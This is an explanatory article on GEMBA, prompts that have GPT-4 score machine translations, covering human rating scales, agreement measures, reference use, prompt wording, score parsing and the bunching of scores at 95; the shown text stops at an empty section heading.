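# Scoring Generated Text with GPT-4: The GEMBA Scalar and Star Metrics, Their Agreement with Human Raters and Their Biases

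## What GEMBA is and what its scores are compared with

GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment) is a set of short prompts that ask a GPT model to score a translation. The model reads the source text and the translation and replies with a number from 0 to 100, one to five stars or a quality label, depending on the prompt. Kocmi and Federmann, both at Microsoft, introduced the prompts in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) and tested them on nine GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They presented the work at the 2023 annual conference of the European Association for Machine Translation.

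A language model that scores translations is called a *judge*. GEMBA has the judge score each *segment*, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, in isolation. The translator being tested is called a *system*, and its score is the average of its segments' scores.

### The trouble with reference translations

People who know both languages can rate translations well, but slowly. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM wrote that human evaluations can take months, and proposed an automatic substitute. BLEU counts how many word sequences in a system's output also occur in a reference, a human translation of the same text, and lowers the score of output that is too short. It became the standard metric in machine translation.

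The weak point of metrics like BLEU is their reliance on a reference, which costs money to produce. For the test sets in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), one professional translated each text by hand and a second confirmed the quality. A reference is also only one of many good answers. Suppose the reference for the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" is "The dog ran outside". "The dog dashed out" is a correct translation and "The dog stayed inside" is a wrong one, but BLEU scores them alike because each has four words and shares only "The dog" with the reference.

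Metrics that use pretrained neural networks handle synonyms and paraphrases better. COMET, which Kocmi, Federmann and their colleagues recommended in 2021, is trained on human ratings of earlier translations. A variant, COMET-src, uses only the source and the candidate text. This is called *reference-free* scoring, and it existed before GEMBA. Unlike COMET, GEMBA involves no training on human ratings. Its prompt contains no rated examples, and the model receives no extra training for the task.

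GEMBA builds on earlier work showing that GPT models translate well between widely used languages, even though they weren't trained specifically to translate. Kocmi and Federmann conjectured that a model that can translate can also tell good translations from bad ones. By the same reasoning, they expected weaker results for languages with little training text, where the model translates poorly. They tested only English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English, and only GPT-3.5 and larger models gave useful scores. Every GEMBA prompt comes in two versions, one with the reference and one without, and the suffix "[noref]" marks the one without.

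### One text at a time or two together

Suppose one system translates the German sentence as "The dog walked outside" and another as "The dog stayed inside". GEMBA is a *pointwise* judge, so it sees one translation at a time and gives it a score. A *pairwise* judge would see both and pick the better one.

Pointwise scores are easy to average, and the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of systems. Scoring 13 systems takes 13 judgments per segment, while comparing every pair of them takes 78. But a pointwise judge doesn't see the other systems' translations, so it may give two translations the same score when a direct comparison would rank one above the other.

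Human evaluation has alternated between these formats. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks that test both translation systems and automatic metrics. From 2008 it ranked systems by comparing their outputs, and in 2017 it switched to scoring single translations. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had annotators mark errors both in one translation at a time and in two side by side. In *contrastive* display, a format between the two, the rater sees several outputs together but still scores each one. The annotation tool described in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) offers this format.

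### The scales behind the prompt names

Two of the GEMBA prompts take their names from scales for human raters.

In *direct assessment* (DA), a rater scores a translation on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. The method comes from *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013), and WMT adopted it in 2017. It is quick and raters need no special training, but the scores vary so much that organisers have to collect many per system.

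The *scalar quality metric* (SQM) gives the rater more guidance. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a scale from 0 to 6 with a short description of each even number: 0 means nonsense, 2 means some of the meaning is preserved, 4 means most of it is preserved with few grammar mistakes, and 6 means the meaning and grammar are perfect. In 2022 WMT combined the two methods into DA+SQM, which keeps the 0–100 slider and adds similar descriptions along it. The main GEMBA prompts are based on DA+SQM.

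The names can therefore mislead. GEMBA-SQM uses a scale from 0 to 100, not from 0 to 6, and Kocmi and Federmann acknowledge that their labels do not match the human methods perfectly. Strictly, the term "scalar" applies only to GEMBA-SQM, but GEMBA-DA also uses a scale from 0 to 100 and differs only in how much of that scale the prompt describes, so both can reasonably be called scalar prompts. GEMBA-stars uses a rating of one to five stars, as in a product review, and a fourth prompt, GEMBA-classes, uses five verbal labels.

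### Where the gold ratings come from

The human ratings that serve as the standard for GEMBA do not come from direct assessment, despite the name of the prompt. They come from a stricter protocol, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). Professionals mark every error in a translation, give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In its common form:

$$\text{MQM} = -5 \cdot (\text{major errors}) - 1 \cdot (\text{minor errors})$$

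A perfect translation scores 0. "The dog walked outside" has a slightly wrong verb, which is a minor error, so it scores −1. "The dog stayed inside" reverses the meaning, which is a major error, so it scores −5. "The walked outside" is missing its subject (major) and has the same wrong verb (minor), so it scores −5 − 1 = −6.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors empirically. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and kept the value that best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. They made exceptions for minor punctuation errors, which have a weight of 0.1, and for segments too garbled to analyse, which have a weight of 25. They also counted at most five errors per segment.

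Their study is the main reason to prefer MQM over direct assessment. Professionals re-annotated ten English–German translations from WMT 2020, three of them produced by humans. The three human translations took the top three places under MQM, but WMT's own raters had ranked one of them last of the ten. A metric that matched the original WMT ranking perfectly would have reproduced that mistake.

MQM is expensive. Trained annotators can cost twice as much as ordinary bilingual raters, and one annotated segment can cost about ten times as much as under DA+SQM. The formula also ignores length, so repeating a text and its translation doubles the penalty although the quality is the same. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compromise, ESA, in which raters mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then set a score from 0 to 100 themselves, with the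 errors still in view. The dog sentence comes from the tutorial for these raters, which tells them to give "walked outside" 80, "stayed inside" 20 and "The walked outside" 5.

The two ways of scoring can give very different results on short texts. In its error-detection task, WMT (2026) starts at 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error an automatic system finds and 2.5 for each minor one. "The dog stayed inside", with "stayed inside" as its one major error, would score 90. The tutorial's score of 20 is closer to what a reader would give a translation that gets the sentence's only fact wrong.

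For English to German, ESA ordered 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's MQM ratings, and it took about a third less time than MQM when the same team ran both. This is good evidence for ESA, though it comes from one language pair. WMT has since moved towards ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. WMT (2026) chose multi-sentence segments and contrastive ESA, which puts three outputs on screen at once. Its references are now machine output that humans have corrected or software has selected, rather than translations from scratch. So "agreement with human raters" in 2026 is not quite the same measure as in GEMBA's 2023 evaluation.

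Their gold ratings were the MQM scores from WMT 2022, which cover 54 sets of translations and about 106,000 segments. Fifteen people produced the scores, seven for English–German and four for each of the other two language pairs, according to Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

### Measuring agreement: pairwise accuracy

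Two measures do most of the work in the GEMBA literature, one for systems and one for segments.

Someone who has to choose between two translation systems mainly needs to know which is better. *Pairwise accuracy*, which Kocmi and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as human raters do:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs where } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{metric}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{human}})}{\text{number of all system pairs}}$$

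Here Δ is the difference between the two systems' average scores. Suppose that human raters give systems A, B, C and D averages of 88, 84, 81 and 60, and that a judge gives them 93, 90, 91 and 78. The judge orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The judge also scores every system 5 to 18 points higher than the human raters do, but this does not affect the accuracy.

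The measure also ignores how close a pair is. When two systems are equally good, their order in the human scores is partly chance, and so is whether a metric matches it. In the 2021 data, BLEU ordered 74.6% of 3,344 pairs correctly and COMET 83.4%. On the 1,717 pairs whose human scores differed by a statistically significant amount, the figures were 88.2% and 96.5%. WMT now uses *soft pairwise accuracy*, which takes into account how certain each difference is. On the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that the hard and soft versions gave very similar scores, but the soft one split the metrics into twice as many statistically distinct groups.

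### Measuring agreement: Kendall's tau

For single segments the usual measure has been *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation. Take every pair of translations and compare the two raters' orders. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same translation first, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The result runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the same order), and chance gives about 0. Ties complicate matters, since a pair with equal scores is neither concordant nor discordant. Kocmi and Federmann used a variant called tau-b:

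$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

where T_h counts the pairs that tie only in the human scores and T_m those that tie only in the metric's scores. The dog sentence can serve again, this time with four translations. The judge's scores are invented.

| Translation | MQM | ESA tutorial score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| The dog walked outside. | −1 | 80 | 95 |
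| The dog stayed inside. | −5 | 20 | 10 |
| The walked outside. | −6 | 5 | 20 |

Both human columns imply the same order. The judge ties the first two translations, reverses the last two and orders the other four of the six pairs correctly, so C = 4, D = 1, T_m = 1 and T_h = 0. Leaving the tie out gives (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60. Tau-b gives 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55. An older WMT variant, which counts a metric's tie as an error, gives (4 − 1 − 1)/6 = 0.33. All three values come from the same scores, so a tau is hard to interpret without knowing the variant.

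This matters for GEMBA because its scores often tie. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed that none of the established variants gives a metric credit for a tie where the human raters also have one, such as when both translations are free of errors. They proposed using segment-level accuracy instead, which is the share of all pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly scores as tied. In the example, that is 4/6, or 67%. WMT has adopted this measure, together with a calibration step that introduces ties into the scores of metrics that rarely produce them.

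Human raters do not agree closely on single segments either. In the ESA study by Kocmi and colleagues, a second group of professionals repeated WMT's MQM annotation of the same translations. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.19, measured with tau-c, another variant of tau. The two ESA groups reached 0.23 and 0.25 against the same WMT scores. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes much of this noise, so a metric can rank systems well and still look mediocre on individual segments.

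### Three biases

Unlike that kind of noise, a bias does not average out, because it pushes many scores in the same direction. Three biases come up repeatedly in work on language-model judges. *Position bias* is a change in the verdict caused by where a text or option appears in the prompt. *Verbosity bias* is a tendency to rate longer text higher than its quality justifies. *Self-preference* is the same tendency toward text from the judge itself or its model family, as might happen when GPT-4 scores a translation by GPT-4.

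## Choosing the scale and writing the prompt

Each of the four GEMBA prompts begins with an instruction that names the two languages and the scale, then gives the labeled source text and translation, and ends with a cue such as "Score:" for the model to complete. None of the prompts defines an error or explains how to weigh grammar against meaning, so the model gets little guidance beyond the descriptions along the scale.

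### The four prompts

GEMBA-DA describes only the two ends of its 0–100 scale. Zero means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". Kocmi and Federmann call it their least constrained prompt because it has the fewest tokens, the word pieces that a model reads.

GEMBA-SQM keeps the same range and adds two descriptions between the ends, "Some meaning preserved" and "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes". The human SQM scale gives each description a number, but GEMBA-SQM doesn't number these two, so the model has to infer where they fall. Equal spacing would put them at about 33 and 67.

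Kocmi and Federmann suspected that scoring might be an unnatural task for a language model, so they also wrote two prompts that ask it to classify. One of these, GEMBA-stars, describes each of its five ratings. Unlike the scalar prompts, it separates translations that preserve some of the meaning into those a reader couldn't understand, which get two stars, and those a reader could, which get three.

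The three lowest labels of GEMBA-classes repeat the descriptions of one, two and three stars almost word for word. The top two labels are "Most meaning preserved, minor issues" and "Perfect translation". This small difference from the star prompt can matter for a single sentence. Four stars stand for a translation with "possibly few grammar mistakes", but "The dog walked outside" has only a slightly wrong verb and no grammar mistake, so the label about minor issues fits it better. To average the labels, Kocmi and Federmann convert them to numbers from 0 to 4.

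For that translation of "Der Hund ist rausgerannt", the reference-free scalar and star prompts contain the following, with the instructions paraphrased and the scale descriptions quoted.

| Part of the prompt | GEMBA-DA[noref] | GEMBA-SQM[noref] | GEMBA-stars[noref] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Score this translation from German to English | Same | Same |
| Scale | Continuous, 0 to 100 | Continuous, 0 to 100 | One to five stars |
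| Lowest point | "no meaning preserved" | "No meaning preserved" | "Nonsense/No meaning preserved" |
| Points between | None | "Some meaning preserved"; higher up, "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes" | Two: "Some meaning preserved, but not understandable"; three: "Some meaning preserved and understandable"; four: "Most meaning preserved with possibly few grammar mistakes" |
| Highest point | "perfect meaning and grammar" | "Perfect meaning and grammar" | "Perfect meaning and grammar" |
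| German source | "Der Hund ist rausgerannt." | Same | Same |
| English translation | "The dog walked outside." | Same | Same |
| Closing cue | Score: | Score (0-100): | Stars: |

On the GEMBA-SQM scale, the sentence belongs somewhere between the two highest descriptions. GEMBA-DA describes only the ends of its scale, nonsense and perfection, so the model has to place the sentence without any description in between. The prompts with several descriptions all list them from worst to best, and the order of rating options can affect which one a judge chooses.

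The reference-based versions keep the scale descriptions but ask for a score "with respect to the human reference" and add a line with that reference, here "The dog ran outside.", between the source and the translation. The model receives both the source and the reference, but the added phrase makes the reference the standard, without any instruction to accept other translations that are just as good, such as "The dog dashed out".

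### GPT-4's results

Kocmi and Federmann ran all eight versions with GPT-4 on the WMT 2022 data. They report system-level accuracy only as percentages, but every accuracy in their paper fits a total of 274 system pairs, so the number of correctly ordered pairs can be calculated from the percentages. The last three columns give Kendall's tau-b for single segments.

| Prompt | Reference | Pairwise accuracy | Correct pairs of 274 | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
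|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Yes | 89.8% | 246 | 0.357 | 0.358 | 0.382 |
| DA | No | 87.6% | 240 | 0.311 | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| SQM | Yes | 88.7% | 243 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.398 |
| SQM | No | 89.1% | 244 | 0.359 | 0.432 | 0.416 |
| Stars | Yes | 91.2% | 250 | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.382 |
| Stars | No | 89.1% | 244 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.404 |
| Classes | Yes | 89.1% | 244 | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| Classes | No | 91.2% | 250 | 0.304 | 0.390 | 0.313 |

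The paper describes GEMBA-DA as the best-performing prompt and lists the success of the least constrained template among its main findings. Its GPT-4 results don't support calling GEMBA-DA the best, because two other prompts scored higher, the star prompt with a reference and the class prompt without one. GEMBA-DA did come first with Davinci-003, an older model from the GPT-3.5 generation.

They don't support crowning stars either. The lead of 91.2% over 89.8% is four pairs. Suppose the two prompts ordered every pair alike except those four, and stars was right each time, which is the most favourable case for stars. If the prompts were really equally good, each of the four pairs would be a coin toss, and all four would go to the same prompt with a probability of

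$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

That is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the prompts also disagreed on other pairs that cancelled out. The pairs also aren't independent. With 14 systems in a language pair, each system takes part in 13 comparisons, so a judge that overrates one system can get several comparisons wrong at once.

The widest gap in the table is ten pairs, between the two leaders and GEMBA-DA without a reference. That gap is harder to attribute to chance than the smaller ones, but eight results allow 28 comparisons, and the largest of 28 gaps may be wide partly by chance. The safest conclusion from the system-level column is that GPT-4 ordered about nine pairs in ten correctly with every prompt.

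The prompts differ more clearly at the segment level. GEMBA-SQM has the highest tau in all three language pairs, both with and without a reference. Its reference-free version does especially well, with taus of 0.359, 0.432 and 0.416. Their average, 0.402, equals that of MetricX XXL, the trained metric that won the WMT 2022 task using a reference. GEMBA-SQM's gain over GEMBA-DA ranges from 0.009 to 0.048. The two prompts differ in little more than the two descriptions in the middle of the scale, so those descriptions probably explain the gain.

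GEMBA-classes with a reference is last in every language pair at picking out bad sentences, with scores of 0.222, 0.267 and 0.273. It is far behind GEMBA-SQM[noref] on this task, but a user who looked only at system-level accuracy would miss the difference, because the two order the same number of system pairs correctly.

### Whether to include a reference

Giving GPT-4 a reference made little difference to system rankings. It increased the number of correctly ordered system pairs by six for DA and six for stars, but reduced it by six for classes and one for SQM. Across the four prompts, GPT-4 ordered 983 of 1,096 pairs correctly with a reference and 978 without.

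For single segments, all four prompts reached a higher tau without the reference in English–Russian and Chinese–English, but three of the four did better with it in English–German. The quality of the references may explain this difference. In the WMT 2022 MQM ratings, the standard German reference lost 0.64 points per segment on average, while the Russian one lost 1.13 and the English one 1.22. A judge that scores against a flawed reference will penalise correct translations where the reference is wrong. Three language pairs are too few to test this explanation, though.

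Another argument against references is one of principle. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) hold that a translation's faithfulness can be judged only against the source, because a reference records one translator's choices. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the target language forces a choice and the reference makes the proposal Mohan's, a translation that makes it Ravi's is equally faithful to the source but disagrees with the reference.

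They also tested how much existing metrics depend on the source and the reference. They took a good translation and replaced either its source or its reference with one from an unrelated example. For German–English, the average COMET score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, the wrong reference changed COMET's scores more than ten times as much as the wrong source did, which shows that a metric can take the source as input and still make almost no use of it.

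A result for COMET can't be assumed to hold for a prompted GPT-4 without a separate test. The concern still applies to GEMBA, because GPT-4 is prompted to give a score with respect to the reference. However, Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which references consistently improved language-model judges, while the source text sometimes made them worse.

Including a reference translation seems to matter less with a newer judge. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rate translations from 0 to 100 and compared its ratings with those of native speakers, on 160 translations in each of five languages. Without a reference, the correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.73 for Khmer to 0.87 for French and Indonesian. Adding the reference changed the agreement by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. Unlike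 in GEMBA, the judge also received a note on the purpose and audience of the translation.

Adding a reference did not reliably improve scoring by either GPT-4 in 2023 or Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Given what references cost, the reference-free prompt is the sensible default. The case for a reference is stronger when the judge model is weak in the language, but the reference then has to be good.

### How much description a judge needs

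GEMBA-SQM's lead over GEMBA-DA suggests that more description helps, though other studies find that it helps only up to a point. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judges three prompts that asked for a score from 1 to 5. The shortest asked only about overall quality. The next named a criterion, such as logicality, and the longest also defined the criterion and described all five scores. The researchers compared the judges' scores with human ratings on eight datasets of summaries, dialogues, stories and reasoning tasks.

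GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion named and 0.469 with the full description. Naming the criterion helped, but describing each score added almost nothing. Smaller models behaved differently. With the full description, Llama 3 8B's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334. None of the tasks was translation, so these figures don't contradict GEMBA-SQM's advantage, but they are a reason not to expect much from describing the scale at still greater length.

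Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied translation, with GPT-5.2 marking errors instead of giving a single score. They wrote a brief instruction, a full one with definitions of every error category and severity level, and a full one with examples. Differences between the prompts could change which errors the model found and which of two translations it ranked higher based on those errors.

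| Instruction | Match with expert error marks (F1) | Correct order of two translations |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 34.2 | 59.7% |
| Full | 31.2 | 58.3% |
| Full with examples | 39.3 | 56.7% |

F1 combines the share of the errors experts marked that the model also found with the share of the model's marks that were correct. The long definitions made results worse on their own and helped only when combined with examples. The prompt that was best at finding errors also had the lowest ranking accuracy, but the gap between the highest and lowest ranking accuracy is only nine of the 300 translation pairs. Popov and colleagues conclude that ranking depends more on the model than on the instruction. Polishing the wording is therefore probably a waste of time for someone who only wants to know which system is better, but someone who wants a list of errors has more to gain from it.

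### Numbers, labels and ranges

Leiter and Eger (2024) ran the broadest search through prompt wordings. In *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, they combined three base prompts, 24 ways of stating the task and ten output formats into 720 reference-free templates. Some task statements were neutral, some were sceptical and some gave dire warnings. The formats included scores of 0 or 1, several numeric ranges, and labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous". Seven open models then rated translations and summaries with every template.

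Some models did better with labels and others with numbers. Leiter and Eger looked at the 2% of prompts whose results agreed best with human ratings on each task. Among these, 90% of the prompts for Llama 3 70B used labels, as did 80% of those for Tower, a model built for translation. The share was 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2, a 13-billion-parameter model that did best with scores from −100 to 100. Training may be part of the cause, since OpenOrca-Platypus2 shares some of its training data with Platypus2 70B, and both did better with numbers.

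The range could matter too. When Leiter and Eger replaced "0 to 100" with "−100 to 100" for all the models, the ranking of the models as judges hardly changed, but replacing it with "−1 to +1" could reorder them strongly. Switching from simple labels to more elaborate ones had a similar effect. They also found that a format's median result over many wordings predicted its success on new data better than its best result. This is a reason to be cautious about the GPT-4 table, which has only one wording for each format.

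They did not run these templates on GPT-4, and the models they tested are now old. But the finding that no scale suits every model is likely to last, so a scale that worked for GPT-4 in 2023 needs testing again on whatever model replaces it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of the scale's range alone. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between humans and models with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if both give the same scores. A judge that always scores ten points too high lowers this correlation but not pairwise accuracy. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025) had earlier compared scales using ordinary correlation, which is also unaffected by such shifts.

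| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, average of six models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale, which the paper's title names as the best, led 0–100 by only 0.013 overall and 0.006 for GPT-4o. For Gemini, 0–5 led at the three lower temperatures (the setting for randomness in the model's replies) and 0–100 led at the highest. The weakness of 0–10 is more consistent, although that scale did best on the open-ended questions.

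The study is limited as evidence about GEMBA because none of its six benchmarks tested translation and raters could give fractions on every scale, so a 3.7 was possible on 0–5, unlike in a choice among five stars. It is still relevant to converting scores between scales. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's ratings to a common range and compared them across scales. Averaged over the models, agreement was about 0.94 on sentence similarity but 0.74 on the open-ended questions. Multiplying a 0–5 score by 20 therefore doesn't reliably produce the score the same judge would have given out of 100.

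### New prompts under an old name

Scores labelled "GEMBA-DA" may no longer come from the 2023 wording of the prompt. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues report GEMBA-DA scores from a prompt they adapted for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompt defines translations scoring up to 30 as unusable, 30 to 60 as preserving part of the meaning, 60 to 80 as good with minor issues, and 80 to 100 as excellent. The researchers instruct the model to consider accuracy, fluency and faithfulness and to reply with a single integer. They also describe the reference as one acceptable translation and tell the model not to penalise equally valid alternatives.

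Some of these changes look like improvements. The remark about alternatives addresses the main objection to reference-based scoring, and the request for a bare integer discourages explanations. But the four described bands make the prompt closer to GEMBA-SQM than to GEMBA-DA, and they change what the scores mean. "The dog walked outside" is a good translation with a minor issue, so it belongs between 60 and 80 here. The 2023 prompt has no such bands, and GPT-4 usually gave translations 90 or more. The bands also overlap at their edges, so a score of exactly 80 could mean either good or excellent.

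Chay-intr and colleagues print their prompt in full, so readers can see the difference. Their scores, such as an average of 89.8 for their main model on one test set, can be used to compare the systems in their own study. They should not be compared with GPT-4's scores from 2023 just because both are called GEMBA-DA.

### Stars or numbers

Star ratings are easy to explain because each of the five has a description in words, so a reader who has never heard of GEMBA can interpret an average of 3.9. The scale is coarse, but this does little harm when comparing whole systems, because their averages can differ by less than a star. For example, a system that gets five stars for 60% of its segments and four for the rest averages 4.60, while one that gets five stars for 55% and four for the rest averages 4.55.

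Scalar scores are better than stars for ranking individual segments and setting thresholds. On the five-star scale, every translation with a small flaw gets four stars, so the scores don't show which to correct first, and there are only four places to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer rankings and more possible thresholds, but the advantage is smaller than the range suggests because GPT-4 gives about half of all translations a 95. Of the two scalar prompts, GEMBA-SQM has better evidence supporting its use with GPT-4.

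*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested whether reference-free GEMBA scores could help decide which English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, a person should review. With a strong judge, a translation that humans had labeled as having a major error was scored as riskier than one without in about 92% of such pairs, the best result of any signal tested. Reviewing the riskiest 10% of translations caught 47.3% of the major errors, which is nearly five times what a random 10% would catch but still less than half. The results also depended on which model did the scoring, so a threshold chosen for one judge can't simply be reused for another.

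## Turning replies into scores: invalid answers, ties and repeated judgments

A GEMBA prompt returns text, and a program has to turn that text into a number. Kocmi and Federmann used the same procedure for all their prompts:

1. Fill in the template for one segment and send it to the model as a separate request.
2. Set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token.
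3. Read the score from the reply. If an explanation follows the number, keep only the number.
4. If the reply contains no score in the expected range, raise the temperature, ask again and keep the first valid score.
5. Average the scores of all segments to get the system's score.

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always get the same reply. Kocmi and Federmann confirmed this by running one of the prompts twice, but only with Davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) ran a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, at a temperature of 1 because Google's documentation advises against lowering it. At that temperature, a second run may give a different score.

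### Invalid replies

Kocmi and Federmann asked a model again when its reply had no usable score, and they counted these replies for each model. Each count is out of 106,758, and a dash means that the paper gives no count.

| Prompt | Curie | Davinci-002 | ChatGPT | Davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 8,048 | 7 | 565 | 0 | 0 |
| DA[noref] | 862 | 0 | 935 | 53 | 0 |
| SQM | 129 | 4,827 | 45 | 1,279 | – |
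| SQM[noref] | 95,131 | 1,763 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Stars | – | 135 | 1,064 | 58 | – |
| Stars[noref] | 86,593 | 135 | 1,924 | 1 | 0 |
| Classes | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Classes[noref] | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 | – |

GPT-4 always returned a valid score with the four prompts for which invalid answers were counted. Davinci-002 gave invalid answers on 4.5% of segments with GEMBA-SQM, and ChatGPT did so on 1.8% with the reference-free star prompt. The ChatGPT figures warrant some caution because the table's caption lists ChatGPT among the exclusions.

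A model can give few invalid replies and still produce poor scores. Curie, a small GPT-3 model, gave only 12 invalid replies with the class prompt, but its labels put just 43.4% of system pairs in the right order, below the 50% expected by chance.

Asking again at a higher temperature makes the result slightly random, but the effect is small if invalid replies are rare. If 1% of a system's scores come from a second attempt and each is 10 points too high, the system's average rises by 0.1 points. The effect could be larger if most of the invalid replies concern one system, which is a reason to count them separately for each system.

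The weakest models gave some segments no score, even at higher temperatures. Dropping such a segment for only one system would mean that the systems' averages covered different texts, so the fair solution is to drop it for all systems.

Keeping the first number in a reply works only if no other number comes before the score. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5-turbo often added an explanation after the score, which does no harm. Ada, another small GPT-3 model, sometimes repeated the scale instead, and one of its replies began "0 = no meaning preserved". A program that keeps the first number would record a score of 0, and because 0 is within the range, the mistake would go unnoticed. The same can happen with a newer judge that discusses the translation before scoring it, for instance if it first restates that the scale runs from 0 to 100. Asking for the score in a labelled field avoids the problem.

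Star ratings need their own parser. Kocmi and Federmann found that GPT models wrote a two-star rating as "2", "two", "2 stars", "two stars", two asterisks or two star symbols. Some replies weren't in English, such as "一星" (one star) and "五" (five). A program that looks only for digits would reject most of these forms and ask again for a rating the model had already given. The other three prompts didn't cause this problem.

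### Scores that bunch at 95

GEMBA-DA uses a continuous scale, but GPT-4 gave only a few different scores. The table shows the share of segments that received each score.

| Score | DA | DA[noref] | SQM | SQM[noref] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| 95 | 53.3% | 60.6% | 44.6% | 49.4% |
| 90 | 21.3% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 14.5% |
| 85 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
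| Below 80 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Other scores above 80 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With the reference-free GEMBA-DA prompt, almost 88% of scores are 90, 95 or 100, and nearly all are multiples of five. According to the paper's text, over three-quarters of the scores from GEMBA-DA with a reference are 80, 95 or 100, but in the paper's table these three make up 68.2%, and 90 is far more common than 80 or 100.

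Kocmi and Federmann note that the bunching may partly reflect real quality, since the systems at WMT 2022 were good. But a judge that used the whole scale would probably still distinguish between a 93 and a 96, and GPT-4 almost never did.

Newer judges also bunch their scores. Guttmann and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash and three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, score WMT 2025 translations from 0 to 100. The scores clustered at particular values with visible gaps between them, while trained neural metrics produced a smooth spread. The human raters also preferred round numbers, most clearly for English–Italian.

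### Why averages survive ties

Suppose two systems translate the same 100 segments and a judge gives them these scores:

| | 100 | 95 | 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 segments | 70 segments | 10 segments | 94.5 |
| System B | 15 segments | 65 segments | 20 segments | 92.75 |

The averages clearly put A first, even though the judge used only three different scores. Now take one translation from each system at random. If the scores are independent, the chance of a tie is

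$$0.70 \cdot 0.65 + 0.20 \cdot 0.15 + 0.10 \cdot 0.20 = 0.505$$

So about half of the pairs tie, while A scores higher in 31% and B in 18.5%. With enough segments, this difference separates the systems. The 1.75-point gap between their averages is about twice its standard error with 100 segments per system and about nine times its standard error with 2,000, roughly the number of source sentences per language pair at WMT 2022. Kocmi and Federmann found many ties between segments but none between systems' averages.

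By the same calculation, two scores picked at random from the actual GPT-4 results tie 41% of the time for reference-free GEMBA-DA and 32% of the time for reference-free GEMBA-SQM. With a reference, the figures are 34% and 29%. Two translations of the same sentence probably tie more often, because every system tends to score high on an easy sentence.

### What ties do to Kendall's tau

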